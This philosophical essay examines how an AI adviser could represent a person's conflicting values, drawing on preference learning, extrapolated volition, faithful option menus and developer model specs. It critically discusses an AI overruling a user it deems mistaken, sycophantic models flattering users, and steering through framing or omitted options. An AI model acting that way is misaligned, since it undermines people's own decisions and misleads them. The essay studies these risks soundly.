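The Bradley-Terry model gives every option a single score. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, the probability that a person picks A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

How often one option is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Options with equal scores are each chosen half the time, an option that leads by 1 is chosen about 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 3 about 95 per cent. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

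Over several weeks, the AI repeatedly asks Ines to compare going, staying and a slightly improved version of going. She picks improved Go over Go 95 per cent of the time, and Go over Stay 50 per cent of the time. Go and Stay must then have the same score. Improved Go leads both by the same amount, so the model predicts that she will also pick it over Stay 95 per cent of the time. If she does so only 52 per cent of the time, no set of scores fits her choices.

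Her admissible weights can produce this pattern. Suppose that each time the AI asks, she settles on a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, with every weight equally likely. Suppose also that the improvement raises Go's career score from 8 to 8.08. Improved Go is better than Go at every weight, so she picks it unless she makes a mistake. Go is better than Stay at half the weights. Improved Go is better than Stay at weights above about 0.496, which make up 52 per cent of the range.

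The AI can still look for the scores that come closest to fitting Ines's answers. If it has asked about each pair equally often, those scores predict that she will choose improved Go over Go 80 per cent of the time, improved Go over Stay 67 per cent, and Go over Stay only 35 per cent. The AI would conclude that she prefers staying to going, although she picked each equally often. Go's score has fallen because she keeps choosing improved Go over it. If the AI had improved Stay instead, and she had answered in the same pattern, it would have concluded that she prefers going.

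*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general result that explains this. When a single score covers choices made on different grounds, the model ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people pick an option over each of the others. Improved Go averages 73.5 per cent, Stay 49 per cent and Go 27.5 per cent.

They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's data. It might be who is answering, which objective they have in mind or, for Ines, the weight she has settled on that day. In their main example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about a grant for poorer ones. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, although poorer students lose far more from this than the others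 gain. They also prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always recover an option's average value across contexts, because a comparison shows which option someone prefers but not by how much.

### When a conflict looks like error

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who has to choose between options she can't compare. They suppose that she combines her values with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. They count her as fully rational, but an observer who assumes the weight is fixed would take some of her choices for mistakes, especially when the options that are better on one value are worse on another.

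An AI's doubt about what a person wants affects whether it lets her decide. In the paper's model, an assistant can act at once, do nothing, or leave the decision to the person. If it has no doubt about what she wants and thinks she makes mistakes, it never leaves the decision to her. In 1,000 simulations, an assistant that learned from 30 noisy comparisons and kept only its single best estimate never left the decision to the person either. An AI that estimated Ines's weight at 0.52 and treated her Thursday answers as slips would have a reason to overrule her on Thursdays.

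Her answers might also vary because she can't detect small differences in value. But at a weight of 0.5, improved Go is worth only 0.04 more than Go, and she picks it 95 per cent of the time, so she can detect small differences at least between two versions of the same option. Comparing a career with a father's care may be harder than comparing 8.08 with 8. Someone with a settled weight of 0.5 who was only dimly aware of it could therefore give the same answers. The pattern is evidence against each option having a single score and every comparison being equally noisy, but it doesn't show that her values are unsettled.

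### Representations that can hold the conflict

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a single score can't express a *preferential gap*, where a person prefers neither option and does not find them equally good. They cite experiments in which people's preferences had such gaps. In their model of human decisions, people first evaluate the options by each of their values, then combine the evaluations as far as they can, and finally act on a ranking that may be incomplete. For Ines, the first stage would produce the scores for career and care, and the second would leave Go and Stay unranked.

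Zhi-Xuan and colleagues review several ways to represent such gaps but don't test them against each other. One is to keep a separate score for each value. Go is (8, 2) and Stay is (3, 7), so neither is higher on both. This records a gap, but it also records gaps where Ines has none. If her father's illness were mild, the scores would be (8, 2) and (3, 4), and neither option would be higher on both, although she clearly ought to go. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) makes the same point with the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which nobody finds hard even though each option is better in some respect.

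Another way is to give each option a range of values. Go runs from 4.4 to 5.6 and Stay from 4.6 to 5.4, so they overlap, as they should. But improved Go runs from about 4.43 to 5.65 and also overlaps with Go, so the ranges don't show that improved Go is better. They leave out the fact that any weight that raises Go's value also raises improved Go's.

A set of weightings keeps this information. Wang suggests building an AI from several reward models that weigh the same objectives slightly differently, and treating one option as better than another only if every model scores it higher. Two models, with career weights of 0.4 and 0.6, are enough for Ines, because an option that scores higher at both ends of her range also scores higher at every weight between them.

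| Comparison | At weight 0.4 | At weight 0.6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and Stay | 4.4 and 5.4 | 5.6 and 4.6 | The models disagree |
| Improved Go and Go | 4.43 and 4.4 | 5.65 and 5.6 | Improved Go is better |
| Go and Stay, if the illness were mild | 4.4 and 3.6 | 5.6 and 3.4 | Go is better |

Wang offers this as a concept and has not built it. A practical difficulty is that models can disagree just because they have too little data. The AI can learn something about Ines from their disagreement only if the weights come from what her standpoint allows.

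#### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a method that learns a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context affects how people judge that option. They tried the method on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. In half of the comparisons, people had picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers did not tell the learning program which half each comparison came from.

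They measured the result with *r*², the share of the variation in scores that the answers account for. In one version of the method, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two together. In another version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower *r*² for the combined data showed that something was missing, even though the method was not given the information that the data mixed two objectives.

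That is encouraging, but a drop in *r*² does not show its cause, because the method counts disagreement between people, careless answers and a conflict within one person all as hidden context. The method also draws each option's score independently, which makes Ines's three figures hard to fit. The version with *r*² of 0.89 assumes bell-shaped distributions, and it can fit her figures only by giving Stay a spread more than thirty times as wide as Go's. Suppose the AI then improves Stay slightly, and Ines again picks the improved version 95 per cent of the time over the original and 52 per cent over the rival. Fitting these new figures would require Go's spread to be more than thirty times as wide as Stay's, so this version cannot fit both sets. A set of weightings can easily fit both, because the weight that applies on a given day is the same for all the options.

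### Questions that leave room for "neither"

To learn a more detailed representation of a person's values, an AI needs more detailed data, such as a record of when the person couldn't narrow down the options. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a chooser with two utility functions that ranked options differently. When offered a pair, the chooser rejected an option only if the other scored higher on both functions. It kept an option that scored 9.47 and 3.05 over one that scored 7.25 and 1.79, but kept both when the alternative scored 9.1 and 8.88, because each option was higher on one function. From 100 such choices among 60 options, their program recovered the shape of both functions. However, the program was given the number of functions in advance, and the chooser followed its rule perfectly.

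Many methods don't let people answer "neither". *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model allows only clear preferences. Other methods keep a set of possible weights, but the set represents uncertainty about which weights are correct. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes that each person has exactly one true utility function and answers without error, so every answer rules out some of the remaining candidates. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also assumes one true set of weights, but allows for mistakes when two options are nearly equal in value.

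With Ines, such a method could produce a precise answer that means very little, because it would depend on which day the AI asked. If the AI asks her on Monday whether she would rather go or stay, she says "go", and it discards every weight below 0.5. On Thursday she would have said "stay", and it would have discarded every weight above 0.5. Either way, if each answer halves the range, five questions reduce its width from 0.2 to about 0.006.

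Wang doubts that large surveys could solve this by letting people say they can't choose, because respondents would have to distinguish options they can't compare from options they find equal or feel unsure about. Choices alone don't help much either, because a choice of Lisbon over Barcelona looks the same whether the person preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it while thinking it over.

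These problems seem more manageable with one person over several weeks. Ines doesn't need to know philosophical terms. If she says "neither", the AI can slightly improve one option and see whether she then chooses it, ask again another day, and ask what she would have to learn to change her mind. It can also ask about cases she has already judged, such as the colleague who moved abroad.

### Simulating her reflection

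A capable enough AI might try to skip the questions by simulating what Ines would conclude if she knew much more and thought for much longer. Yudkowsky proposed something like this for humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should consider what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

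He introduces three measures of how far one can trust such an extrapolation:

- *Spread*: how unpredictable the result is. If half of the simulations of Ines go and half stay, the spread is large.
- *Muddle*: how far the result contradicts itself. Ines would be muddled if she would wish she had stayed whenever she went, and wish she had gone whenever she stayed.
- *Distance*: how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

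Yudkowsky does not expect extrapolation to always give an answer. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and asks a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. It also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, likewise has the AI act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes predictably agree. So even if simulations of Ines were divided between going and staying, they might give an AI good reason to warn her against letting the year go by without doing either.

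Yudkowsky calls these measures *ad hoc*, and spread does combine three things that matter separately here: results that are random, fixed but unknown, or too hard to compute. A 50–50 split might mean that Ines's values leave the question open, or just that the AI has a poor model of her.

#### Which simulation counts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a deeper problem for the view that a person's values are whatever an idealized version of her would value. There are many ways to idealize her, they may lead to different values, and it is hard to say why any one of them should determine what her values are. He considers three ways to choose between them.

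One approach is to use a standard that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes, such as having all the relevant information. But the order in which she learns things may affect which values she settles on. Ines, for example, might read a carer's memoir before or after she visits the laboratory abroad. And if knowing some of the facts can't settle which of two basic values she should put first, knowing all of them may not either, at least on the Humean view that facts don't determine which ends to pursue.

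Another approach is to idealize Ines in the way she would choose now. She may be divided about that too, if she trusts both what she feels at her father's bedside and what she thinks after two weeks away. Her present views about how to reflect could also be mistaken, and this approach would put them beyond criticism.

The last option is to use the method that her idealized self would endorse. But that is circular, because finding out what her idealized self would endorse already requires a method of idealization. The test is also too easy to pass, since, as Carlsmith notes, even brainwashing can leave someone glad to have gone through it. In a milder case, he imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. They think they have learned something, but an altruist who hasn't read it may think they have been corrupted. If no standard of value exists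 apart from the idealization, it is unclear who is right.

Lukas Gloor reaches a similar conclusion in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He calls a person's values *under-defined* if there is no uniquely correct way to identify them, given everything there is to know about her. One sign is that small changes in how she reflects would lead her to confidently adopt very different values. Another is that she would remain unsure even if she were perfectly wise and informed. He thinks people partly discover their values and partly have to create them.

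Gloor also describes choices that anyone setting up such a reflection would have to make. Someone who reflects alone for years may become lonely, but the company she is given may influence her. An AI adviser's phrasing may also affect her. The outside world might be paused while she thinks, but that would remove the urgency that leads some people to devote themselves to a cause. In Ines's case, if her father's illness doesn't progress while she reflects, the simulation leaves out much of what makes J2 pressing, and its result might favour the post for that reason alone.

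#### What simulation could still contribute

Defenders of idealization can reply that the procedures might mostly give the same answers. If Ines decided to go in nearly every simulation, whatever she read first and whoever kept her company, it would be odd to insist that her values left the choice unsettled merely because nobody could name the one correct procedure. Carlsmith allows that people's idealized selves may agree on a good deal. For example, probably none of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. A defender can therefore treat the procedures like admissible weightings, and count an answer as determinate when all the reasonable ones give it.

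This reply is strong, but a Humean constructivist starts from the values Ines has now, so on that view the reply lets simulation provide evidence about those values but not settle them. A simulated Ines who chooses the post after a thousand years may have found a trade-off that the real Ines already accepts. Or she may have formed a new conviction along the way, in which case the simulation shows only that Ines *could* come to favour the post. To tell these apart, the AI could ask why the simulated Ines changed her mind and put the same consideration to the real one. If the real Ines recognises it as something she has long believed, it belongs to her standpoint. If it is new to her, or she can't follow it, the simulation doesn't yet show whether her current values favour the post.

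Agreement between simulations is also weaker evidence than it looks when they share a flaw. An AI that had learned a single score for each of Ines's options could run a thousand simulations and find that she stayed in nearly all of them, just because it had scored staying higher from the start.

### What the AI could justifiably report

The AI can give Ines one of three reports about a claim such as "you ought to take the post":

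- *Determinate*: every weighting that the evidence leaves open gives the same verdict.
- *Unknown*: the weightings give different verdicts, and there are still questions that might well narrow them down.
- *Probably unsettled*: the weightings give different verdicts, and a careful search has stopped narrowing them down.

The AI can give a determinate report without knowing why a range of weights remains. If Ines's father were only mildly ill, she ought to go whether the range reflected the AI's ignorance or a real gap in her values. The AI should also report on each claim separately. It can tell Ines that she ought to let her sister know by the end of the month, and still say that it doesn't yet know whether she ought to go.

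It is hard to decide when "unknown" should become "probably unsettled". That depends partly on how thoroughly the AI has searched for an answer. Suppose the AI starts by giving even odds that Ines's values settle the matter, and that a careful search would find an existing answer 80 per cent of the time and never find one that wasn't there. If that search finds nothing, the probability that her values are unsettled rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 per cent. If a hasty search would find an existing answer only 20 per cent of the time, finding nothing raises the probability to only about 56 per cent.

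The AI's starting probability also matters. An AI whose designers shared Street's expectation that most conflicts have an answer might begin at 20 per cent, and one whose designers agreed with Greif might begin at 80. After the same careful search, the first would put the probability at about 56 per cent and the second at about 95. Ines would need to know how thoroughly the AI had searched and what it had assumed beforehand to judge how much weight to give its report.

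## Presenting the options

Suppose the AI has searched carefully and tells Ines that her values probably don't settle whether she should go or stay. She still owes her sister an answer by the end of the month, so she asks the AI what to do. It could recommend one option, or set out the options and leave the choice to her.

Ines's values don't support a recommendation. If the AI tells her to go, it treats career as having a weight above 0.5, but her standpoint allows any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and gives no reason to prefer the upper half of that range. The extra weight on career must therefore come from the AI or the people who trained it. Ines asked what follows from her own values, and this recommendation would also depend on someone else's.

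The AI has good reasons not to recommend that Ines go or stay, even though neither choice would be a mistake by her own standards. These reasons can't include a rule that everybody ought to make their own big decisions, because a Humean constructivist denies that any value binds everyone. On the gap reading, "you ought to go" isn't true, so a plain recommendation would misinform her. The AI may also be wrong that her values leave the question open, and a recommendation would probably end her search for an answer. Many people want to make a decision like this themselves, and if Ines is one of them, that wish is part of her standpoint. If she isn't, and asks the AI to pick for her, it could do so and tell her that the pick was arbitrary.

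### Which options belong on the menu

A *faithful menu* lists every option that is best on some admissible weighting, and no others. It also lists the value each option serves and what the person gives up by choosing that option.

Ines has more than two options. She could keep her present job and visit her father at weekends, which scores 2 for career and 5 for care. Or she could spend six months of the year abroad and six at home, which scores 5 for career and 4.5 for care.

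| Option | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.6 | On the menu? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (8, 2) | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Stay (3, 7) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Visit at weekends (2, 5) | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | No |
| Divide the year (5, 4.5) | 4.7 | 4.75 | 4.8 | No |

Staying is better than weekend visits for both her career and her father, so it is the better option however she weighs the two. The AI can therefore leave weekend visits off the list of options without favoring either value.

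The divided year is a less obvious case. It is better than going at a weight of 0.4 and better than staying at 0.6, so neither going nor staying beats it throughout the range. But at least one of them beats it at every weight in the range, so "She ought not to divide the year" is determinately true. Ines could easily miss this, because the divided year comes second at both ends of her range and looks like a safe compromise. If it still attracts her, she may value a balance between the two parts of her life for its own sake, and then two scores are too few to describe what she values.

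A small improvement would also put the divided year on the menu. With a care score just above 5, it would be the best option at a weight of 0.5. One more point on each score would end the conflict, because the divided year would then be worth at least 5.7 at every admissible weight, while going is worth at most 5.6 and staying at most 5.4. So the AI might help Ines more by asking whether the laboratory would let her do some of the work from home than by describing the two existing options at length.

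If no such improvement is available, her menu has two options. She can go, which helps her career but means giving up most of a year with her father while he is ill, or she can stay, which helps her father but means giving up the post. The AI should add that, on every weighting, she ought to do one or the other and tell her sister in time. If her father were only mildly ill, going would be the only option on the menu, and the AI should simply tell her to go.

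### Advisers that start from the user's values

Philosophers proposed AI advisers of roughly this kind before chatbots became common. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes software that gathers facts and works out which option best meets the user's own moral criteria. Someone who cares about animal welfare but has no time to research egg producers could ask it which eggs to buy. For users who have never put their values into words, it could also ask questions and infer rules from the answers.

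Each piece of advice is conditional: if these are your principles, you ought to do this. That suits a Humean constructivist well. But Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that the software could rank options by how closely they comply with the user's standards, and mark the closest. Ines's standards produce one ranking if career has a weight of 0.4 and another if it has a weight of 0.6, so the software would have to choose a weight for her before it could mark a single option as closest. It could instead give her two conditionals, that she ought to go if career has more than half the weight and ought to stay if it has less, which is close to a faithful menu.

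Giubilini and Savulescu would also build in "moral filters", so that the adviser refuses to help with killing or stealing whatever the user values. Because these filters come from outside the user's standpoint, they may remove an option that a faithful menu would include. Giubilini and Savulescu defend them on practical grounds: people with different values have to live together, and societies already enforce some basic rules without settling whether those rules are objectively true. The filters would not remove either of Ines's options.

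Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this kind of adviser leaves people too passive. Once a user has entered her values, she can only accept or reject the result. She needn't understand how the advice follows from her values, and nothing prompts her to question them. If the machine broke down, she might decide no better than before she used it.

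Their alternative is a system that questions the user the way Socrates questioned people. The user proposes an answer first, and the system then checks her facts, asks what she means by unclear words and looks for gaps in her argument. It can also warn her that she is short of sleep or hasn't eaten. She always makes the final decision. In a follow-up, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that AI improves people morally only if it strengthens their ability to decide for themselves.

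Lara and Deckers describe an early example, a teaching program about Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in an accident and demanded that his doctors stop treating him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. The program repeatedly asked them whether the doctors should let him die, then showed them something that might change their minds.

Ines could use an assistant like this, especially for questions about what she means by looking after her father, but one of its functions would work badly for her. Lara and Deckers don't want a user's judgments to rest on "irreconcilable reasons". When a user justifies one judgment by everyone's happiness and another by respect for persons regardless of happiness, they want the system to ask for a "meta-criterion" that makes the two coherent. This would help Ines if she already accepts such a criterion and hasn't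 noticed. If she doesn't, an assistant that keeps asking will push her to make one up, so it would need to accept "I don't have one" as an answer.

### Showing a range of views

A different approach starts from disagreement between people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes several ways a language model could reflect more than one set of values. An *Overton* model, named after the range of opinions a public finds acceptable, gives all the reasonable answers to a question in one response. A *steerable* model answers from a particular viewpoint when asked to. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as people in some population do.

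The last of these is little use to Ines. If 70 per cent of people would tell her to stay, the model would tell her to stay about 70 per cent of the time, but their opinions aren't evidence of what follows from her values. An Overton response is more like a menu, but it covers the range of views held by the public. It might include the view that children should sacrifice almost any career for a parent, which Ines has ruled out by limiting how much career she would give up for a point of care. For someone with unusual values, such as Ann with her blades of grass, it might leave out the only answer that fits. A faithful menu would combine two of these ideas by steering the model to Ines's standpoint and then showing every answer that her standpoint leaves open.

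*AI Moral Enhancement* contains a related proposal for several AI conversation partners, each speaking from a different wisdom tradition. For a Humean constructivist, the diversity of the traditions matters less than the possibility that one of them might help Ines notice something she already accepts. A partner that talks about duties to parents could do that, though it could also persuade her of something new.

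### Chang's argument for returning hard choices to people

Ruth Chang wants AI systems to recognise hard choices, by which she means choices between options that are on a par. In a column for the New Statesman (2021), she criticised AI designers for treating values like lengths or weights. She wrote that the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding one's newborn child do not fit on one scale of units. She also criticised the assumption that if neither of two options is better, they must be equally good and one can choose by flipping a coin.

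Chang doesn't want to restrict AI to giving information. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that machines already make choices for people, such as who gets a mortgage, and will make more of them. So designers should build machines that can identify hard choices and bring in a person when they arise.

Chang's argument relies on a difference between parity and the other diagnoses. If the options are incomparable, or Ines doesn't know which is better, or no fact settles it, Chang thinks the relation between them permits Ines to choose arbitrarily. With vagueness, for instance, she may tighten the vague concept either way. Parity doesn't permit this, and she has to either commit herself to one option or drift into it. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang told an Oxford audience in 2025 that a machine can predict how a person would commit but can't make the commitment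 for her. If the machine acts on its prediction and the person never commits, their values will differ.

On this account, the case for returning Ines's choice to her is strongest if going and staying are on a par. If it is indeterminate which is better, Chang's view permits Ines to flip a coin, but it doesn't follow that an AI may flip one for her without asking. The AI often won't know which of these two cases it is dealing with, because the evidence that separates them is weak, and asking her is acceptable in both.

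Chang and her colleagues have started to turn the idea into software. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models. One system would alert a hiring committee when two candidates present a hard choice. The committee would then decide which values matter most, and its answer would change how the system handles later cases. The team is also building a prototype app for personal decisions. A user enters a choice, and the app identifies whether it is hard, takes her through the values at stake and asks what she might commit to. Ines would be an obvious user. The app's usefulness will depend on how well it identifies hard choices, because someone whose values already contain an answer she hasn't noticed needs help finding it before anyone asks her to commit.

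Wang objects that putting a person in the loop is not enough in many settings where AI agents work. An agent that has to act within seconds, or thousands of times a day, can't stop to discuss values. Ines has until the end of the month, so the objection doesn't apply to her, but it limits how far her case generalises.

### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published rules that apply to conversations like this one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes an example much like Ines's. A user who is no longer sure she likes her partner asks whether to break up with him. In the approved answer, the assistant tells her that "only you can decide" and asks when things began to change. OpenAI rejects an answer that tells her to move on, because that answer makes the decision for her.

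This example belongs to a section with the highest level of authority, so users and other companies cannot override it. Under a separate rule, the model should generally answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing the law, social norms and different cultural views without taking a stance, though it should plainly condemn things like slavery. Users and companies that build on the model can change this default. OpenAI also forbids the model to steer people in pursuit of its own agenda, and says steering can include selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints and refusing to discuss a controversial topic.

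These rules date from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated the document again in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes concerned teenagers, false premises in users' questions and how clearly models describe their own limits.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, relies more on judgment than on rules for particular cases. Claude should offer balanced perspectives where they are relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. Anthropic's summary, *Claude new constitution*, includes good judgment "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement" among the central aims. Anthropic is also concerned about scale, because a model that talks to many people can influence a society in a way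 no single adviser can. If a widely used model favoured careers even slightly, it would tip every user who was evenly divided about a job abroad towards taking it.

OpenAI's approved answer about the break-up doesn't bring in an outside value, but it falls far short of a faithful menu because it doesn't tell the user what her options are or what she would give up with each. That may be right for a first reply, when the model has almost no information about her. After several weeks of questions, Ines could reasonably expect a fuller answer.

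OpenAI's rules also sort questions by type (facts, tastes, moral issues, big life decisions), not by whether the user's own values settle them. Whether to leave a sick parent is a big life decision, so a model that followed the break-up example closely might tell Ines that only she can decide, even if her father were mildly ill and every admissible weighting favoured going. She would then miss an answer that follows from her own values. OpenAI does warn against "false neutrality", but only on questions where no valid opposing view exists, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The warning wouldn't cover Ines's case, because plenty of people could validly oppose her going, even though for a Humean constructivist her own values would settle the question.

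In OpenAI's example, when someone insists that the model pick a side in a debate, the model flips an imaginary coin and announces the result. The model is honest about where its answer came from. By Chang's standard, flipping a coin would be acceptable if the question is indeterminate, but not if the options are on a par.

### Why no menu is neutral

A menu can influence Ines even if every sentence in it is true. The AI decides what to put first and how much detail to give. It can describe going as "leaving your father with strangers" or as "arranging professional care". It can also list going once but split staying into three options: working part-time, taking a break from work, and studying. Three of the four entries then involve staying, which may make staying seem the normal thing to do. The definition of a faithful menu doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't specify how finely to divide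 the options.

Leaving out options can matter too, and OpenAI says omission can be a way of steering. The divided year is left off the menu because its care score is half a point too low, and people can't estimate such scores to half a point. If the AI gave it 4.5 when Ines would have given it 5.5, it has removed an option her values support.

The objection is right that the AI can't avoid influencing her, but some ways of presenting the options influence her less than others. A list that puts staying second still includes it, while a recommendation to go may not mention it. The objection also needs evidence about how much AI advice changes people's decisions.

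#### Experiments on AI advice

In an early experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. For their paper, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, they had 767 Americans read one of these answers before judging one of two such cases themselves. One was whether a bystander should divert a runaway trolley towards one person, and the other was whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop it. People tended to agree with the answer they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. Yet 80 per cent said the advice hadn't affected their judgment.

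That last figure is a problem for anyone who hopes users will notice and correct for an adviser's influence. But trolley cases are remote from most people's lives, and someone may give up an opinion about them more easily than an opinion about her own father.

Luettgau and colleagues (2025) studied real decisions in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. In their UK trial of 2,302 people, participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. At follow-up, 75 per cent said they had taken its advice. In the longer run, they were no better off than people who had only chatted casually with it. The 75 per cent figure probably overstates the AI's influence, because participants reported their own behaviour and some would have done the same thing anyway. Even so, it suggests that if an AI told Ines to go, she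 might well go because of that advice.

A model can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more. Ines would be easy to flatter, because she is sure on Monday that she must go and on Thursday that she must stay. An AI that described each option more warmly on the day she favoured it would misrepresent the options, and she would probably rate it highly as a result.

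All three studies concern advice that takes a side or flatters the user. They give a good reason to avoid recommending an option when nothing in Ines's values supports it, but they don't measure how much a balanced list of options would have influenced the same people.

### What a fairer menu costs

Some of these influences are fairly easy to reduce. The AI could describe each option in the same terms, with one sentence on what it serves and one on what it gives up. It could list the options it left out and explain why, so that Ines can correct a score. It could also ask her, as Lara and Deckers would, to write down her own options before its list shapes her thinking.

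If the AI chooses the order of the options at random, its menus won't push users as a whole towards careers or towards parents, but Ines sees only one order, and it may still influence her. A better method is to show her the menu twice, a few days apart, with the order reversed. If she picks the first option both times, the order is probably influencing her. If she picks going both times, that is some evidence that she favours it, though she might only be remembering her earlier answer.

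Each of these steps takes time. Giubilini and Savulescu wanted an adviser partly because people at a supermarket shelf can't stop to collect and compare all the relevant facts, and a long menu with a list of omissions would bring that problem back. If an assistant handled twenty small choices a day for Ines and each menu took two minutes to read, she would spend forty minutes a day reading menus. She may also have little energy while her father is ill. It seems reasonable to spend several hours on the post and almost no time on the eggs, but someone has to decide which choices deserve a full menu, and that will often be the AI. It could save her time by showing a short version first and giving details on request. Many people would read only the short version, so the AI's decisions about what to include would matter even more.

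## Leaving the conflict unresolved

Ines has to go or stay, because the laboratory won't hold the post forever. But she could choose one option and keep valuing her career and her father as she does now, with no view about which matters more. Whether that would be a failing depends on how coherent a person's values need to be.

### Three demands for coherence

People who say that someone ought to be coherent may be making any of three demands:

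- *No flat contradiction*: she should not judge both that something is a reason to act and that it isn't.
- *No self-defeat*: she should not act in ways that leave her worse off on every admissible weighting of her values.
- *A complete ranking*: for any two options, she should have a view about which is better, or hold that they are equally good.

Street's argument from what valuing consists in supports only a narrow form of the first demand. In the passages Sankaran quotes, Street says nobody can make the two opposed judgments "simultaneously, in full awareness". Someone who is sure on Monday that she must go and on Thursday that she must stay never makes both judgments at once. Street's rule about means, from the Rome example, supports part of the second demand.

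Neither rule requires a ranking. If valuing things required ranking them completely, a person without a complete ranking would value nothing. It would be strange to say that a woman values nothing when she sits up with her father at night and reads the laboratory's papers while he sleeps.

A well-known argument is meant to derive the third demand from the second. Suppose the laboratory has offered Ines better terms, which raise Go's career score from 8 to 8.3. She turns them down to stay, which her values permit, since staying is better at a weight of 0.4. A week later she changes her mind and gets the post back on the original terms. Her values permit this too, since going is better at a weight of 0.6. She has now swapped the better terms for the worse ones and lost between 0.12 and 0.18 points, depending on the weight. Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*, because a trader could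 charge her for each swap and start again. Someone with a complete and consistent ranking of the three options would not make both swaps.

But Ines can avoid the loss without a ranking. She only has to remember what she has turned down, and refuse anything worse than it at every admissible weight. Oddly, whether she may take the post on the original terms then depends on an offer that no longer exists, and some people will think a rational person should ignore offers she can no longer accept. Still, the policy prevents the loss, so the argument does not show that she must rank everything.

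### Where the authority of coherence comes from

If the nature of valuing doesn't require a complete ranking, a constructivist has to find another source for that demand. Yonatan Shemmer looks for one in his essay *Constructing Coherence*. According to Laurence's (2013) review of the book containing the essay, *Constructivism in Practical Philosophy*, Shemmer separates strict norms of instrumental rationality from broader norms of coherence and offers a constructivist justification of the broader ones.

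For a Humean, a justification of this kind would have to start from the person's own values, so coherence would have authority over Ines to the extent that something she values supports it. She may well want her life to make sense to her as a whole, and J5 gives her a reason to decide by the end of the month. But J5 requires only a decision, and she can tell her sister "I'm going" without believing that her career matters more than their father.

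*Constructivism in Practical Philosophy*, another review of the book, published by E-International Relations, reports that Shemmer compares constructivism with coherentism about knowledge, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. He partly answers the charge that constructivism is circular, but finds that the process of construction can never reach a decisive conclusion. Ines's case suggests one way this could happen. She might revise her values because she cares about coherence, and her revised values might then give coherence more or less importance than before. If the process has no natural end, she can't be making a mistake merely because she hasn't finished it.

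*Practical coherence* (2012), a book chapter, starts from the idea that people need to settle conflicts among their norms rationally, and that they do this by building coherence. That need gives Ines a good reason to look for connections between J3 and J4, but much less reason to make up a ranking once a careful search has found none.

Demands for coherence can also conflict with each other, as Nora Heinzelmann argues in *Rationality is not coherence* (2024). One norm requires people to intend what they judge they ought to do, and another requires them to keep their intentions over time, other things being equal. Heinzelmann argues that a person sometimes can't satisfy both, and that rationality is better understood as responding to the reasons one has. Ines is a possible but unclear example. On Thursday she still has Monday's intention to go but now judges that she must stay, and this change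 of judgment may mean that other things are no longer equal.

### Frankfurt's case against ambivalence

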